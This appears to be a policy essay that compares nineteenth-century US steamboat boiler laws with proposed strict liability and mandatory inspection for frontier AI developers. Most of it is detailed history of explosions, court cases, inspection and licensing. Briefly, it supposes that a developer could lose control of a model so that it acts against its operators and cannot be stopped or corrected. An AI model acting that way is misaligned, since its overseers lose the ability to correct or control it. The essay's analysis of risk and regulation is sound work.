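# Strict liability and mandatory inspection for frontier AI, judged against the steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852

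## Boiler explosions, AI risk and the legal tools for moving accident costs

The United States Congress passed laws in 1838 and 1852 to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. They were the first federal safety laws for a private industry, and together they used most of the tools that governments still use on dangerous technology: easier lawsuits for victims, criminal penalties, compulsory inspection of the machine, and licences for its operators. Neither law made boat owners pay for every explosion regardless of fault, though many people believe otherwise.

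Some lawmakers and legal scholars now want comparable rules for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Whether that is a good idea depends partly on which steamboat-era tools changed what boat operators did, and partly on whether their modern counterparts would change what AI developers do.

### How a boiler worked, and why it burst at the landing

A steamboat boiler was a closed iron drum, mostly full of water, with a fire at one end. Hot gas from the fire passed under the drum, then through flues, iron tubes that ran through the water, and up the chimneys. Steam collected at the top of the drum and flowed to the engine, where its pressure pushed a piston that turned the paddle wheels. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the mature design used on the "western rivers", the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries.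 It had up to seven drums side by side, each about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with riveted wrought-iron walls a quarter of an inch thick.

Eastern steamboats on calm rivers ran at boiler pressures of 4 to 8 pounds per square inch, while western boats started at 50 to 125 and exceeded 200 by the mid-1850s, according to *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008), a history of one boiler safety device. The high-pressure engine was light enough for shallow water and strong enough for swift currents. It was also cheap to build and easy to repair in a region short of capital and skilled labour. The hot water in the boiler was as dangerous as the steam. Water under pressure stays liquid well above its ordinary boiling point, and if the boiler tears open, part of that water turns to steam at once. A western boiler held hundreds of gallons, and Bernhardt equates the energy in one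 cubic foot of boiling water, at 60 to 70 pounds of pressure, with that of a pound of gunpowder.

Most explosions happened at or near a dock, because the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the engine's main shaft and stopped when the boat stopped. Crews kept the fire burning at landings to avoid the delay of raising steam again from nothing, so the water boiled away and was not replaced. Boilers typically had only one inch of water over the flues, against about 14 inches in a railway locomotive. Once the water fell below the flues, they could glow red, soften and give way. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts two of the worst cases, and both fit this pattern. The *Helen McGregor* blew up in February 1830 while preparing to leave the Memphis waterfront, and the *Moselle* in April 1838, just after taking on emigrants from a raft above Cincinnati. A separate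 pump that worked while the engine stood still, which rivermen called the "doctor", came into wide use only in the years just before 1852.

Crews also raised the pressure on purpose. Each boiler had a safety valve that released steam when the pressure climbed too high, and Voulgaris, in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*, describes engineers who tampered with it to win races. Bernhardt adds that engineers disliked and habitually disabled any device that limited their steam, because a boat that ran short of power in a strong current could hit rocks or another vessel.

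Few of these men understood what they were handling, and some had served apprenticeships of only three months. Many people blamed explosions on hydrogen gas forming inside the boiler, or on electricity. From 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the practical sciences, used federal money to test such theories, even blowing up boilers in a quarry. Its investigators found that the water did not break down into explosive gas, and that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as surely as a sudden one. But the separate printing of their report was only 500 copies, and Langlois and colleagues doubt that many people on the rivers knew of it. The other obstacle to safer boilers was money. A safety device could cost $150 or more, and many owners thought wrought iron too expensive when cast iron would do.

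### The dead, and who bore the loss

Louis Hunter, whose 1949 history of the western steamboat is heavily relied on by later writers, estimated that about 3,270 people died between 1816 and 1848. According to Langlois and colleagues, the estimate covers the whole country, not only the western rivers. It also runs ten years past the first federal law, passed in 1838, so it cannot be the death toll that led Congress to act.

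Other totals for about the same three decades are lower. Thomas Haldeman, a steamboat captain, told the Commissioner of Patents in 1850 that 233 explosions had caused 4,660 casualties, including 2,563 deaths. Those totals work out to exactly 20 casualties and 11 deaths per explosion, so Haldeman probably multiplied averages instead of adding up the casualties from each explosion. David Denault, an economist who reviewed the evidence in 1993, put the deaths at 2,221. Bernhardt gives both figures and calls Haldeman's slightly exaggerated. Denault's looks more reliable.

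The death toll before the 1838 act was smaller still. Multiplying Denault's yearly death rates by yearly traffic, both printed in Langlois and colleagues, gives roughly 650 explosion deaths on the western rivers from 1825 through 1837, then 282 more in 1838 alone. About four-fifths of the country's explosion deaths happened on those rivers, so the national total by 1838 was probably nearer one thousand than the "over two thousand" in the publisher's summary of Routledge's *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*. Van Tyne's *Steamboat Accidents, Loss of Life, &c*, a list sent to the House of Representatives in 1840, also supports the lower figure. It counts 1,733 deaths since 1830 from all steamboat accidents, including fires and shipwrecks, though it has many gaps.

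The death toll is uncertain even for a disaster as famous as the *Moselle*. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) gives 81 dead, Voulgaris 136, and Langlois and colleagues 151. *Invention & Technology* estimates that more than 300 people were aboard and 117 survived, which would imply more than 180 deaths.

Snags (sunken trees that tore open hulls) and other obstructions caused nearly three-fifths of all steamboat accidents up to 1849, according to Hunter, as quoted in the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Steamboat Disasters*. But explosions killed far more people per accident. A document that the U.S. Congress printed in 1840 lists 41 accidents on western waters in the previous year. Four were explosions, and they killed 39 of the 46 people who died.

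The loss fell first on the crew beside the boilers and on the passengers, whose cabins were often directly above. It could also fall on people with no connection to the boat. When the *Knoxville* blew up at a New Orleans wharf in December 1850, one boiler flew through the cabin of the next boat, the *Martha Washington*, and landed in the ladies' cabin of a third. The *Knoxville*'s iron safe flew over two boats and hit another.

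The owner lost the boat, which Van Tyne valued at $18,000 on average, calling that "a small estimate". By 1842 underwriters no longer covered steamboats against boiler explosions, according to *Administration and "The Democracy"*, Mashaw's (2008) history of early federal administration. Owners seldom paid for the rest of the loss. Few victims sued, partly because people of the time were slow to go to court and partly because many owners had no money to pay a judgment. The heirs of a dead passenger also could not count on a right to sue in every state.

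Economists call the part of a loss that falls on other people an external cost. Suppose a separate feed pump costs $500 and removes a one-in-a-hundred chance of an explosion that would cost the owner an $18,000 boat and everyone else $100,000 in deaths, injuries and wrecked property. (These figures are invented, apart from the price of the boat.) The pump saves the owner an expected $180, one hundredth of $18,000, which is less than its price. Counting everyone's losses, it saves an expected $1,180, which is more than its price. If the owner had to pay the other $100,000 as well, the owner would have a financial reason to buy the pump.

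Making owners pay for accidents does little about dangers that nobody understands, beyond giving owners a reason to study them, but it can do a good deal about dangers that people understand and tolerate because safety costs money. Steamboats posed both kinds of danger. A review of Mashaw's work in the Claremont Review of Books argues that steamboat owners already had "powerful incentives" to prevent explosions but did not know how, so government's useful contribution was research. That is partly right. An owner who stood to lose an uninsured boat had reason to prevent explosions, and no court judgment could have made an engineer of 1830 understand steam. But rivermen knew from experience that low water and explosions went together, even if they could not say why, and an engineer who disabled a safety valve knew what the valve was for.

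### What a victim must prove

Suppose a boiler bursts at a wharf and the steam scalds a passenger. The boiler is in pieces, some of them in the river, and the engineer who was watching its water level is dead.

Under negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents, the owner is liable only for failing to take reasonable care. The passenger has to prove the injury, what the owner or crew did wrong (such as letting the water run low or hiring an incompetent engineer), and that this mistake caused the explosion. The explosion destroys most of the evidence of the mistake and its effect, and the owner holds what survives.

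The 1838 act used a presumption of negligence, which shifts the burden of proof to the owner. The passenger proves that the boiler burst and caused the injury, and the court treats the explosion as proof of carelessness until the owner shows otherwise. An owner with good records, a sound boiler and a competent engineer can still win.

Strict liability removes the question of care altogether. The passenger proves the explosion and the injury, and the owner pays, however careful everyone was. Proof of cause still matters, since someone hurt on a crowded wharf must show that this boiler did the damage and not another boat's. The rules part company when the facts are unclear or the owner is blameless:

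| What the evidence shows | Negligence | Presumption of negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer carelessly let the water run low | Owner pays | Owner pays | Owner pays |
| Nobody can tell why the boiler burst | Victim bears the loss | Owner pays | Owner pays |
| The owner took every reasonable care, and the iron had a hidden flaw | Victim bears the loss | Victim bears the loss | Owner pays |

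With boilers the middle row mattered most, because an explosion so often destroyed the evidence of its own cause.

All three are rules about who pays after an accident. They can prevent accidents only indirectly, by giving an owner who expects to pay for explosions a reason to spend on precautions (anything that makes harm less likely or less severe). The owner chooses which precautions to take, and he knows the boat better than any official does. But the rules work only if he believes he will have to pay. Their effect weakens if victims do not sue or cannot prove the cause, or if the owner is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award, as he might be if his only asset was the steamboat that exploded.

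Inspection and licensing work before anyone gets hurt. An inspector examines the machine and can order repairs or keep it out of service. The most informative examination for boilers was the hydrostatic test, in which the inspector filled the boiler with cold water and pumped in more to raise the pressure above its normal working level. Cold water stores very little energy under pressure, so a weak boiler would leak or split instead of exploding. A licence is official permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. It can attach to a boat or to a person, such as an engineer who has passed an examination. Because officials can revoke it, they have leverage over people with no money to lose.

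These tools work even when the owner has no money and no victim goes to court. They depend on an official who knows what makes a boiler safe and whom the owner cannot choose or bribe. Mashaw uses the same division to describe the 1838 act, which required some inspection in advance but relied heavily on liability and penalties afterwards. A legislature can use both kinds of rule at once, and each may fill gaps in the other.

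### Frontier AI and the harms at issue

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so last year's frontier model may no longer qualify. A single model can write, program, do research and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. In late 2026, the leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

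The case for special liability or licensing for AI rests mainly on a few very large harms rather than the many everyday ones. A model might give someone the expert help they need to make a biological or chemical weapon. A criminal or a hostile state might use it to find and exploit weaknesses in the software that runs hospitals, banks or power grids. Or its developer might lose control of it, so that it acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop or correct it.

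Such harms would be almost purely external costs. A steamboat passenger had bought a ticket and could in principle have picked a safer boat. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a stranger started with a model's help may never have dealt with the developer, and is in the same position as the people aboard the *Martha Washington* when the *Knoxville*'s boiler came through the cabin. Steamboat owners could not pay damages because they were poor, but a frontier developer may also be judgment-proof against a catastrophe that kills many thousands of people, even if it is one of the richest companies in the world.

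## The 1838 act, which presumed negligence and left inspection to owners

Congress passed its first steamboat law on 7 July 1838, ten weeks after the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati. The act helped victims who sued by presuming negligence, and it made careless crews liable to imprisonment. It also required regular inspections, which owners had to arrange and pay for.

### The *Moselle* and the politics of the act

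The *Moselle* had a reputation as the fastest steamboat afloat, and another boat had recently come close to matching her. In White's account, which relies on an 1856 steamboat directory he finds slightly sensational, her captain left Cincinnati on 25 April 1838 determined to protect that reputation. The boat was fuller than usual. Onlookers thought the steam looked unusually high, and one man got off in protest. Then all four boilers exploded at once. The mayor held a meeting the next day, where those present condemned careless operators and called on Congress to act.

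Two other explosions within two months were about as deadly. *Subchapter M Is The Latest In A Series Of Marine Regulatory Systems*, a short history in the river trade publication Waterways Journal, reports that more than 100 people died on the *Oronoko*, four days before the *Moselle* exploded, and more than 100 on the *Pulaski*, off the Atlantic coast in June.

Congress had been considering boiler laws since 1824. Langlois and colleagues describe a bill of 1832 that would have paid for inspections with federal money and made it unlawful to build up steam at a stop without enough water, but it failed. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and several other states followed, but Invention & Technology judges these laws virtually ineffective because each applied only to travel within its own state. President Andrew Jackson told Congress in 1833 that the accidents were "in a great degree the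 result of criminal negligence". His successor, Martin Van Buren, also pressed for a law, and the Senate passed a bill early in 1838. The House acted after the *Moselle* exploded.

Most early supporters of regulation were Whigs, the party friendlier to federal economic projects. Most opponents were Democrats, who appealed to the property rights of boat owners. Yet Jackson and Van Buren were both Democrats. Langlois and colleagues explain that Democrats tended to favour measures that worked after an accident and needed no new administration, with the presumption of negligence as the typical example. That preference explains much of the act's design. It left explosions to the courts and had judges appoint private individuals as inspectors, without creating a federal office to support them.

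Historians disagree about how strong the resistance to federal regulation was. John Burke, who wrote the standard article on the subject in 1966, thought Congress had to overcome serious constitutional doubts. Mashaw finds Burke's evidence weak and cites the legal historian David Currie, whose review of the debates found that nobody in either house had raised a constitutional objection. Members could still have opposed a federal inspectorate for other reasons.

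According to White, Timothy Childs, a Whig, proposed a much harsher rule in the House, an amendment that would have fined the owner $5,000 for every death in a boiler explosion. The Senate replaced it with the presumption of negligence. As White describes it, the fine depended only on the death and not on whether the owner had taken care, so it would have worked much like strict liability, except that it was a penalty and not compensation. Fines for four deaths would have exceeded the $18,000 that an average steamboat was worth, and even the lowest count of the *Moselle*'s dead, 81, would have meant a fine of $405,000. White thinks that fines on this scale might have scared investors away from steamboats, but also that the act was toothless without them.

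### Duties, crimes and the burden of proof

The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* first required every steamboat to have a new federal licence by 1 October 1838. An owner who ran a steamboat without one had to pay $500 for each violation, half of which went to the informer. Some of the act's thirteen sections dealt with lifeboats, fire hoses and signal lights. Sections 3 to 7, 12 and 13 mattered for boilers.

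Section 7 was meant to prevent explosions on the waterfront. Whenever a boat stopped, the master had to open the safety valve to keep the pressure down, or pay a $200 penalty. In a report that Congress printed in 1840, the Senate's commerce committee explained that this was dangerous on many boats. If the feed pump was not running while the valve was open, the boiler lost water faster, exposing the flues sooner. The steam gauge still showed normal pressure or less, so the engineer thought the boiler was safe. White believes the section probably caused more explosions than it prevented, but he offers no count to support this. Langlois and colleagues could not detect any effect of the 1838 act on explosion rates.

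Section 12 made it manslaughter, punishable by up to ten years' hard labour, for a captain, engineer, pilot or anyone else employed on board to cause a death through misconduct, negligence or inattention. Prosecutors did not have to prove any bad intention. A captain could also be guilty because of what his engineer did. In *United States v. Farnham* (1853), the Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York made the captain responsible for how the other officers did their work, unless their authority was expressly independent of his.

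But section 12 applied only to people who worked on the boat. An owner who stayed ashore and hired the cheapest engineer he could find did not risk prison. In *Charge to Grand Jury* (1846), McCaleb, a federal judge in Louisiana, told jurors that only a civil suit for damages could make owners suffer. The modern seaman's manslaughter statute, which originated in section 12, covers more people. Marine News (2006) reports that after the Staten Island Ferry accident of 2003, prosecutors used it to get guilty pleas from the pilot and from an official who worked on shore.

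Section 6 required owners to employ enough "experienced and skilful engineers". Owners who neglected to do so were responsible for all damage to passengers' property from an explosion or an engine failure. As worded, the section did not require a passenger to show that the unskilled engineer had caused the explosion, so in that respect it was tougher than the presumption of negligence. But it did not cover injuries or deaths. The act also did not define a skilful engineer or provide for anyone to examine him.

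Section 13 set out the presumption of negligence. It applied to suits over injury or property damage caused by a burst boiler, a collapsed flue or another harmful escape of steam. The accident counted as "full prima facie evidence" of negligence, which was enough for the plaintiff to win unless the owner showed that neither he nor anyone working for him had been negligent.

Section 13 did not impose strict liability, because an owner who proved that his crew had taken every reasonable care owed nothing. In practice the difference was smaller than it appears, because the owner had to prove that no member of his crew had been negligent, sometimes after the explosion had killed the engineer.

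American courts were moving towards similar rules without legislation from Congress. In *Stokes v. Saltonstall* (1839), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the overturning of a stagecoach was prima facie evidence of the driver's negligence. Langlois and colleagues likewise think that ordinary law would have held steamboat owners to a high standard anyway. Section 13 probably made the most difference to people who were not passengers, such as those on the wharf or on neighbouring boats.

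### An inspection that the owner bought

The act required hulls to be inspected every year and boilers every six months. The owner or master applied to the local federal judge, who appointed one or more skilled people with no stake in manufacturing engines or boilers. The inspector examined the boiler and wrote a certificate that gave its age and his opinion on whether it was "sound and fit for use". One copy went to the customs officer who issued the boat's licence, and the other hung on board where the public could easily read it.

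Such a certificate is useful to a passenger only if dangerous boilers are usually refused one. The 1838 procedure made refusal unlikely, partly because an inspector's only income from the job was the five dollars the owner paid him for each inspection. He was entitled to the fee even if he condemned the boiler, but the owner then had no reason to hire him again. Where the judge had appointed several inspectors, nothing in the act stopped an owner from picking the most lenient.

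Even an honest inspector could not judge a boiler's strength by looking at it. According to the Senate committee's report to the U.S. Congress, the only practicable way to measure that strength was the hydrostatic test. The act did not require the test, so inspectors seldom used it. A visual inspection could not show that a boilermaker had weakened the plates by forcing rivets through misaligned holes, or how much strength an old boiler had lost to overheating. Langlois and colleagues call even a thorough visual inspection "essentially useless" without a pressure test. Some inspectors also missed visible defects. White writes that engineers on the *Lost Warren* had just patched a hole in the boiler. They did not mention the patch, and the inspector did not notice it.

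The act also set no criteria for passing a boiler, such as a minimum thickness for the iron or a maximum pressure, so an inspector who wanted to fail a doubtful boiler had only his own opinion to set against the owner's. The Senate committee knew of inspectors who had signed certificates without going on board, taking the master's word that everything was in order. The law provided no punishment for this, not even dismissal. Even a properly issued certificate described the boiler on only one day in six months, and an engineer could hang an extra weight on the safety valve the day after.

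A certificate was little evidence that a boiler was safe, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 boilers are dangerously weak, and that inspectors certify all the sound ones and 95 of the weak ones. Then 95 of the 995 certified boilers are weak, or 9.5 percent, compared with 10 percent of boilers before inspection. If a pressure test caught 80 of the 100 weak boilers, only 20 of the 920 certified boilers would be weak, or about 2 percent.

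### The presumption in court

Frederick King, a former waiter on the *New World*, was travelling free on her from Sacramento to San Francisco in June 1851 when a boiler flue exploded. The scalding disabled him for life. A federal district court awarded him $2,500, and the owners appealed. Their defence, as set out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Steamboat New World et al. v. King*, looks strong. A state inspector had allowed the boat 40 pounds of steam per square inch, a federal inspector had allowed 35, and neither had found fault with her boilers. Two of the crew swore that she was carrying only 23 pounds at the time. The owners also argued that because King had paid no fare, they owed him nothing unless their crew had been grossly negligent.

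The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for King in May 1854. Justice Curtis wrote that careless handling of a boiler was serious enough to make the owners liable even to someone travelling free, and that in any case section 13 had removed the need to prove gross negligence after an explosion. The owners therefore had to prove that their crew had not been negligent, and the Court examined their evidence.

The Court concluded that the *New World* had been racing the *Wilson G. Hunt*, which had been a quarter of a mile behind. Whichever boat reached the town of Benicia first would pick up between 25 and 50 passengers, and one passenger had watched the engineer run to a window ten or fifteen times to look back at the *Hunt*. The *New World*'s master said nothing about racing or the steam pressure, and her chief engineer could not remember how much steam he had on. The Court would not accept the racers'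 own word that they had been careful, and it did not believe the figure of 23 pounds for the steam pressure. The only dissenting judge objected to the Court's jurisdiction, not to its view of the facts.

Nobody established what the pressure had been or why the flue gave way. Under the ordinary rule, King would have had to prove negligence without that evidence, and he might well have lost. The decision also undercuts one of White's criticisms of section 13, that an owner counted as negligent only if he had broken one of the act's own vague rules, because the act does not mention racing.

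The other case arose from the explosion of the *Louisiana* at New Orleans in November 1849, which White says killed 150 people or more. One was an enslaved man weighing freight for another steamboat, about thirty feet away. His enslaver, Alice Matilda Porée, sued the *Louisiana*'s captain for the loss of her property. The defence suggested that electricity, or something like it, had built up in the boiler and that no care could have prevented this. It also showed that the boilers had passed an inspection within the previous six months and would have passed again on the day they exploded. In *Porée v. Cannon* (1859), Chief Justice Merrick of Louisiana held that none of this rebutted the presumption of negligence. Burnt and discoloured metal pointed to low water. Porée kept her award of $900. She could sue because the law treated the man as her property, whereas the family of a free worker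 killed beside him might have had no claim.

Both boats exploded before Congress passed the 1852 act, so neither court had to decide whether the presumption survived it.

### Few prosecutions and fewer suits

Explosions remained common under the act. Waterways Journal counts at least 70 from 1841 to 1848, with more than 600 deaths. It gives no source, but David Denault's figures, which Langlois and colleagues print, imply 85 explosions and 668 deaths in those years on the western rivers alone.

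The Journal also reports 18 prosecutions under the manslaughter section in ten years, with nine convictions, punished mostly by fines. These numbers are less reliable, because no scholarly count confirms them and section 12 provided for hard labour, not fines. If they are roughly right and the ten years ran from 1839 to 1848, prosecutors acted on at most 18 of about 100 explosions on the western rivers.

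The trial of John Taylor, engineer of the *Virginia*, shows how hard it was to convict anyone. His boat blew up at a landing on the Ohio in March 1849. The evidence against him in *United States v. Taylor* (Circuit Court, D. Ohio, 1851) was damaging. A three-pound wrench had been hanging from the safety valve's lever to hold it down. About an hour before the explosion, the pilot had found Taylor reading a pamphlet by the engines and remarked that the boat was going faster than usual. The judge told the jury that an engineer's ignorance was no excuse.

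Taylor's lawyer suggested that the boat might have tilted against the bank, so that the water ran to one side and left part of the boilers dry, or that the iron might have been bad. He argued that the prosecution had to rule out these innocent explanations, because section 13 presumed negligence only in civil suits. The jury acquitted Taylor. If a passenger had sued the *Virginia*'s owners over the same explosion, the owners would have had to rule out carelessness. The prosecutor complained that the people who could have testified about explosions "were usually all destroyed". Public opinion was another difficulty. McCaleb had noticed in 1846 that the public accepted any plausible excuse from a boat's officers and assumed that where there was no malice there was no guilt.

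Civil suits should have been easier to win, but few people brought them, and many owners were too poor to pay. In 1840, according to Langlois and colleagues, about half of western steamboats belonged to groups of two to four people and nearly a third to larger groups. Corporations owned almost none. The *New World* was unusual, a first-class boat whose owners could afford to take a case to the Supreme Court. Even so, King waited almost three years for a final judgment, and Porée waited nearly ten.

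The crew faced another barrier. The *New World*'s lawyers argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that a boat was not liable to its own workers for the negligence of their fellow workers, citing decisions from Massachusetts, New York and England. If they were right, firemen and deckhands, who worked closest to the boilers, could seldom use the presumption.

In February 1848, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, *Supplementary to an act, approved July seventh, eighteen hundred and thirty-eight*, tried to fix some of these problems. Two disinterested witnesses would have watched every inspection, for a dollar each. If an explosion killed anyone, the owner would have paid a fine of $500 to $5,000 unless he could prove that the cause was beyond his control. The bill would have required customs officers to report each explosion to the federal prosecutor, and the prosecutor to bring a case.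 Half of the fine would have gone to the injured or to the families of the dead, so victims would no longer have needed to sue. The bill combined a presumption like section 13's with a smaller version of Childs's fine. But it still did not give inspectors a pressure test, and the owner would have paid the witnesses as well as the inspectors.

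## The 1852 act, which tested boilers and licensed engineers

In December 1848 Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, reported to the Senate on why boilers were still exploding. Congress had asked him whether changes to patent law would help, and Mashaw recounts that he thought they would not. Inventors had already patented more than four hundred safety devices, but Burke found none of them foolproof. He blamed the people who ran the boilers, and his main proposal was to train, examine and license engineers. He also wanted to strengthen the right to sue rather than add more regulation. He would have let the heirs of a dead passenger sue in every state, and made shareholders pay when a steamboat corporation owed damages. His report confirms the Waterways Journal's count of prosecutions under the 1838 act. According to the report, six of the nine convicted men later escaped some or all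 of their punishment.

Congress accepted the idea of licences but otherwise did nearly the opposite, adding a little to liability and a great deal to inspection. Its *Act to Amend an act entitled "An Act to provide for the better Security ..."* became law on 30 August 1852 and had 44 sections, against 13 in the 1838 act. The main rules took effect on the western rivers on 1 January 1853 and elsewhere two months later. Explosions became much rarer in the years that followed.

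### A passenger boat's year

Under the 1852 act, the owner or master of a 300-ton passenger boat based at Cincinnati applied in writing to the port's two inspectors, one for hulls and one for boilers. The 1838 act had let one person judge both, and Burke had found that almost nobody understood both.

The inspector of hulls checked that the boat was sound and properly equipped. A river boat of this size needed two fire pumps, two boats (one of them a metal lifeboat), a life preserver or float for every passenger, twenty fire buckets and five axes. Woodwork had to be at least eighteen inches from hot metal unless air or water separated them. The inspectors could also order a trial run.

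The inspector of boilers carried out the hydrostatic test and checked for blocked pipes, cramped flues, faulty gauges and bad safety valves. He could also put one valve out of reach of the whole crew. The boat had to be able to keep the water at least four inches above the flues "whether such vessel is in motion or not". This requirement addressed the main cause of explosions at landings.

If both inspectors approved, they swore to a certificate before an official and sent it to the customs collector. The certificate recorded the dimensions of each boiler, the test pressure, the highest permitted working pressure, the safety valves and the route. The inspectors had to declare their "deliberate conviction" that the boat could run "without peril to life". The owner paid the collector $25 for the year's inspections and received the boat's licence. A copy of the certificate had to hang where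 passengers would see it, and the penalty for carrying a passenger without it was $100.

Under the 1838 act, an owner could then expect no further inspection for six months. The 1852 act required inspectors to examine arriving and departing boats without notice, often enough to catch neglect. Suppose that in June the boiler inspector found a cracked feed pipe on the Cincinnati boat. He would give the master written notice of the required repair. The master could object to the local board, which consisted of the two inspectors, and then to the region's supervising inspector, who would reconsider the case from the start. If the master lost and sailed without making the repair, he and the owner became liable for any harm the crack caused to passengers.

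The inspectors could also refuse a certificate at the outset, provided they gave written reasons. The owner could appeal or fix the fault, but no other board could inspect the boat until he had dealt with the objections. Collectors sent one another the names of rejected boats, except to and from distant San Francisco. Running a rejected boat carried the $500 penalty for operating without a licence.

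Between inspections, the crew had to keep to the figures on the certificate. Anyone who deliberately weighted a safety valve, or ran the boiler above its permitted pressure, faced a $200 penalty and up to eighteen months in prison. Letting the water fall below three inches over the flues carried a $100 penalty, unless it was an unavoidable accident, and if the boiler then burst, the offender could go to prison for six to eighteen months. John Taylor, the engineer of the *Virginia*, had escaped conviction in 1851 because nobody could prove that his mistakes caused the explosion. The new act made it a crime to deliberately weight a safety valve, for example by hanging a wrench on it, even if the boiler did not burst.

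### How much steam a boiler could carry

Congress set the standard for all high-pressure boilers as a new, well-made boiler 42 inches across, with inspected iron plates a quarter of an inch thick. Such a boiler could work at up to 110 pounds per square inch, and the inspector tested it at 165. He had to set the limit for every other high-pressure boiler by comparing its strength with the standard, and then test it at one and a half times its own limit.

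The act did not explain how to make that comparison. A modern engineer would use the formula for a thin-walled cylinder, in which *p* is the pressure inside, *d* the diameter, *t* the thickness of the wall and *s* the stress, meaning the pull on each square inch of iron:

*s* = *p* × *d* ÷ (2 × *t*)

For the standard boiler at 110 pounds, this gives 110 × 42 ÷ 0.5, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. A boiler 48 inches across, made of the same plate, reaches that stress at a lower pressure, because the steam pushes on a wider area but the same amount of iron holds the boiler together. Its working pressure would be 110 × 42 ÷ 48, or about 96 pounds, and its test pressure about 144. If corrosion had thinned the plates of a 42-inch boiler to three-sixteenths of an inch, the formula would also give lower limits, with a working pressure of about 82 pounds and a test pressure of about 124.

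Narrower boilers are stronger, and the formula would allow a 36-inch boiler a working pressure of about 128 pounds, but the act capped the test pressure at 165 pounds and therefore the working pressure at 110. Bernhardt puts western boats above 200 pounds by the mid-1850s, nearly twice the legal maximum, so either the cap was poorly enforced or his figure describes exceptional boats.

The margin was modest compared with earlier proposals. According to Mashaw, a House committee's bill of 1832 would have tested boilers every three months at three times their working pressure, while the 1852 act required only an annual test. The margin was even smaller for low-pressure boilers, which were common in the East, because inspectors could let them work at three-quarters of the test pressure. Owners could also ask for a test at lower pressure if they accepted a lower working pressure, which might suit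 an owner with an old boiler and no need for speed.

The compulsory pressure test was the biggest improvement on the 1838 law. But a boiler that passed the test could still fail months later if the engineer let the water run low, so the act also needed its rules on water levels.

The act also regulated boiler iron. Manufacturers had to stamp every plate with their name and the quality of the metal, and making or using a boat's boiler with unstamped plates carried a $500 penalty. A manufacturer who used somebody else's stamp to deceive buyers was fully liable to anyone injured as a result. The inspectors complained repeatedly to the Treasury about false stamps, which they could not prevent.

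### Inspectors who did not depend on the owner

From 1852 the Treasury paid inspectors salaries. Owners, who had paid inspectors directly, now paid their fees to the Treasury, so an inspector lost no income by condemning a boiler.

Owners still paid for inspections under the 1852 act, but they could no longer choose whom they paid. Their fees rose from $15 a year under the 1838 rules, which covered one hull inspection and two boiler inspections, to between $20 and $35, depending on the size of the boat. Langlois and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that western owners wanted the government to pay for inspections and that the new law "did just this".

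The customs collector, the federal district judge and the supervising inspector jointly chose the local inspectors, subject to the Treasury Secretary's approval. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors, with the advice of the Senate. The supervising inspectors earned $1,500 a year, checked the local boards' work, and met at least once a year to write common rules. They could report a negligent board to the Secretary, who could dismiss its members. The salaries in the act add up to about $56,000 a year for 59 inspectors.

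Several other rules discouraged corruption. An inspection was void if the inspector had a personal interest in the boat or was in business with someone who did. An inspector who took any unauthorised payment lost his job and could be imprisoned for six months. One who deliberately gave a false certificate could be imprisoned for the same term and fined up to $500. Prosecutors could now charge an inspector who signed a certificate without going aboard.

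The inspectors had ties to the industry, almost unavoidably, since few other people understood boilers. Mashaw identifies several early supervisors from old newspapers. John Shallcross of Louisville had been a steamboat captain and an inspector for insurers. William Burnett of Boston had been indicted for manslaughter, and acquitted, after fifteen passengers drowned in an 1845 accident that followed a steamboat race on the Hudson. He also held a patent on an arrangement of safety plugs for boilers. The conflict-of-interest rule did not prohibit this, because it covered only the boats a man inspected.

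Inspectors' pay was a weakness of the act. An inspector in New York or New Orleans received $2,000, but one in Vermont got $200. Although the work was not necessarily full-time, the supervisors told the Treasury in 1853 that some salaries were too small to keep competent people. In July 1853, Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* accused the New York inspectors of being "too free and easy" with owners and claimed that most steamboats in the district still did not comply. In a reply the magazine printed three weeks later, the chief inspector blamed other officials for failing to supply proper instruments. Both complaints could be true, and paying inspectors a salary did little to improve inspections if they had no test pump.

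Enforcement was lenient at first. Congress let inspectors give a boat ninety extra days to comply if its owner was not to blame for the delay, and inspectors reported violations to prosecutors only if the violations continued after a warning. But Mashaw finds that the supervisors moved quickly to fill gaps in the law. One of their early rules set out in more detail how a boiler's permitted pressure depended on its diameter.

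### Licensed engineers and pilots

The 1838 act required owners to hire skilful engineers but provided no way to tell who was skilful. From 1852, engineers on passenger steamers needed a licence, as did pilots, who steered the boats. The inspectors examined each engineer and considered his "character, habits of life, knowledge, and experience". A licence placed an engineer in a class and lasted one year. It cost $5 the first time and $1 to renew. The penalty for hiring an unlicensed man was $100, and the man faced the same penalty for taking the job.

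Burke had wanted a fixed course of training and a strict examination. Congress left the standard to the inspectors, who guarded that power. When an engineers' association in Cincinnati suggested that inspectors follow the results of examinations set by engineers' societies, the supervisors refused. The inspectors may have had less control over the licensing of pilots. Mark Twain, a former pilot, wrote that a new pilot needed the signatures of two licensed pilots, and that once every licensed pilot belonged to the same association, it could shut out newcomers. The act does not require these signatures, so if Twain was right, the requirement came from somewhere else.

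Some owners had supported licensing, and Langlois and colleagues suggest two reasons besides a concern for safety. Licensing might move part of the cost of training and selecting engineers from owners to the engineers or the government. It might also protect careful owners from being undercut by those who hired cheap, unqualified engineers. Hiring such an engineer saved an owner money, but if every owner did it, explosions would frighten passengers away from all of them, and no owner could prevent that alone.

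A licence also gave inspectors some power over men with no money to lose. The inspectors could summon witnesses and question them under oath, and they had to suspend or revoke the licence of anyone whose incompetence or negligence had endangered life. The first reported case was in March 1853, after the *Fall City* and the *Pittsburgh* collided in fog on the Ohio. The Cincinnati inspectors found that the pilots had not sounded bells and whistles every two minutes, as the rules required, and suspended them, but only briefly because the rules were new.

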